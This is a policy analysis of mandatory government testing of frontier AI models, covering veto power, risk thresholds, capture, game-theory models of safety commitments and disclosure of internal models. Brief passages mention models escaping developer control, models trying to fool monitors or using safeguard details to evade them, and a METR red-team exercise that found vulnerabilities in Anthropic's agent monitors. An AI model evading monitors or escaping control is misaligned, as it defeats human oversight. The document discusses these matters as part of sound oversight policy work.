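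#### With or without a power to block

The law could require labs to submit models without giving officials a veto. Officials would receive every powerful model 30 days before release, test it and give the lab their findings, and the lab would decide whether to release it. This would end the selective sharing of recent years, and the lab would have less to fear from a mistaken result. But the lab could still ignore a warning. A veto would prevent that, but it would also make openness riskier for the lab, since the testers' findings could block the release.

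The choice matters less than it seems in the United States, because the government has already removed models without a law written for that purpose. When the Office of Rep. Lieu announced a bill to require a way of shutting down AI systems, it complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. A statute could at least specify what evidence officials need, how fast they must decide and where the lab can appeal.

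Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, uses the same two figures to define catastrophic risk, but requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" rather than imminent. This difference could decide a case, because a test showing that a model would help a terrorist make a weapon can rarely show that a terrorist is about to try.

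Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic says the bill reflects policies it has openly advocated since June. A precise threshold would probably make labs more willing to share models early, but the one in this bill would also leave officials unable to act on many of the dangers that early testing is meant to find.

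#### The case against a mandate

The most immediate objection is delay. If the regulator has too few testers, models will queue, and queues at the American tax office can be long even when companies pay for the service. A deadline after which the lab may release the model would limit the delay, but if the regulator fell behind, the lab could release an unsafe model.

CAISI is already short of testers, and a duty to submit models would add to its work without adding staff. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would give the government time to recruit. But that is longer than the gap of about 13 months between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The commerce secretary would have emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

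Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to fix with money. Testers depend on labs for access and expertise, and private testers for fees as well. Some testers will also hope to work for a lab later. Anthropic's draft would let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to approve everything, but an evaluator known to be strict may still get fewer customers. California is trying to control this through a law, described by CIO Dive, that provides for a public register of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

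Labs might also leave countries with strict rules, or keep their best models out of them. Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues note in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) that companies have sometimes released models late, or not at all, in the EU and Britain. The threat is serious for Britain, a modest market for an American company. It is much weaker for the United States, where the leading Western labs have their staff, computers and largest customers. A duty that applied to every model sold there would still apply to a lab that moved its headquarters abroad.

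A lab could challenge an American law in court, perhaps by arguing that a model is speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that licensing would survive even if the First Amendment covers AI models, because a licensing procedure gives developers enough safeguards. No court has ruled on licensing for frontier models.

Supporters of a mandate answer that voluntary testing covers only what companies allow. In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups made that argument to Senate leaders and asked for compulsory independent tests before both public release and internal use. California has taken a middle course with SB 53, which makes companies produce evidence now that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. The law responds to a dilemma that Singer and colleagues describe in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*: lawmakers who act early may lock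 in bad rules, while those who wait leave the public exposed. Gathering evidence first is sensible for risks that grow slowly, but less reassuring if the first good evidence of a risk is a disaster.

### Who decides that the duty applies?

A duty to submit "dangerous" models would fail in the same way as prior consultation if each lab judged the danger for itself, so the trigger has to be something an outsider can check.

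Computing power is the easiest measure to check before training begins, and *Certified Safe* uses it, but it is crude. It would cover some harmless models and could miss a smaller model trained with better methods. A rule could also use spending. The Office of Rep. Obernolte explained that the FRONTIER Act would cover developers with large investments in AI research, so that small companies could avoid the paperwork. Accountants can verify spending, but a spending threshold would cover rich companies whether or not their models are dangerous.

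The NSA's secret benchmark measures ability directly, at least for cyberattacks. But officials can apply it only to a model they know about and can use, so it can't prompt a lab to come forward.

A better rule might require any lab above a public threshold for computing power or spending to notify the testers of each new model, and then let the testers choose which models to examine fully. A lab could still cheat by hiding a training run, but that is a much clearer offence than being too optimistic about risk. The EU already requires notification based on a threshold, but it doesn't routinely test the models afterwards.

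### Would binding promises be enough?

Some researchers have used evolutionary game theory to study whether voluntary promises could work better than rules that apply to every company. In these models, companies compete repeatedly and copy the strategies that earn the most.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing for a large prize. A careful team pays for safety at every step. A reckless team moves v times as fast, but with probability d it suffers a disaster and loses everything.

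Two reckless teams win prizes v times as often as two careful ones, but keep them only with probability 1 − d, where d is the risk of disaster. Ignoring the small cost of safety, both teams are better off being careful if v(1 − d) is less than 1. If recklessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast (v = 1.5), caution is better for both when d is above about 33%. But a careful team that meets a reckless one loses the race, so the population settles on caution only when d exceeds 1 − 1/(3v), or about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, most teams are reckless even though they would all be better off if they were all careful.

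Punishing all recklessness can fix this, but it also slows teams when the risk is below 33%, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues therefore let teams promise one another to be careful. A promise takes effect only if both teams make it, and a team that breaks it is punished by being slowed down. Teams that refuse to promise go unpunished. In much of the middle range, the successful strategy is to be careful with a rival that has promised and reckless with one that hasn't, so refusing brings no advantage. Recklessness becomes rarer in that range and continues where the risk is low.

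This suggests that labs might agree to early testing if each lab's promise depended on its rivals making the same one, and if breaking it carried a penalty. The White House Accord has no such penalty. But the model is about careful development rather than sharing with a government, and it assumes that the other team or an institution can see a broken promise and punish it.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that companies must hire. A regulator chooses whether to pay for good testing, and companies see its choice before deciding whether to be careful. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, the scheme fails. Good testing deters companies from being unsafe, so regulators catch nobody, lose their income and stop investing in testing, and companies become reckless again. Paying regulators unless they miss something they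 should have caught works much better. A flat fee doesn't help, because a lazy regulator earns as much as a thorough one. Anthropic's draft would allow a flat fee, since it requires only that an evaluator's fee not depend on its findings.

Under the better payment scheme, the government must be able to discover what the private testers missed, so it needs skilled testers too. Bova and colleagues also found that an equally skilled government regulator would reduce risk more than the private market, but would restrict more companies whose risks count as worth taking in the model.

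That last conclusion depends heavily on who suffers from a disaster. In the basic version of both models, only the reckless company loses. In an example from Bova and colleagues, the average disaster risk is 50% and companies gain a fourfold increase in speed. Letting them take the risk is still mostly better in the model, because 50% is below the 75% threshold for that speed. If a disaster also caused public harm worth nine times the prize, the same arithmetic would lower the threshold to 7.5%. Bova and colleagues likewise found that excessive regulation was no longer an important concern when they added large harms to the public.

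Neither paper tests its results against the behaviour of real labs. The first models 100 teams and the second models 50 companies and 50 regulators, all learning by imitation, whereas a few frontier labs negotiate directly with governments and watch one another closely. A 2026 review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, still lists the effect of scandals and shared safety work on developers' incentives as an open question. The models are useful for spotting a badly designed incentive, but they can't show whether a voluntary scheme or a mandate would work better in Washington.

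### Models the public never gets

Rules tied to public release don't cover models that labs use only for their own work. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs disclose what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards exist and who is in charge. For example, a lab would state how long a model works without human direction, what share of the model's changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors.

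Existing laws leave open most of what labs must disclose. SB 53 requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what labs should disclose about the models. Under their plan, the public would get a general description, while regulators or evaluators bound by confidentiality would see the details. They accept that labs would still fear that a regulator will dislike what it reads. A reader or a misbehaving model could also use details of the safeguards to get around them.

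Outsiders can find flaws that a lab has missed. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This was a single exercise at a willing company, so it doesn't show what a general rule would achieve. But an outsider could not have found those vulnerabilities by testing the public model.

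In Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The SAFE AI Act goes further by requiring tests before internal use. Labs update their internal models often, so fully testing every version would be impractical. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, and a regulator could use the same schedule to decide when to test. The regulator would still have to rely on the lab to say what counted as a major update, unless government evaluators were working inside the company.
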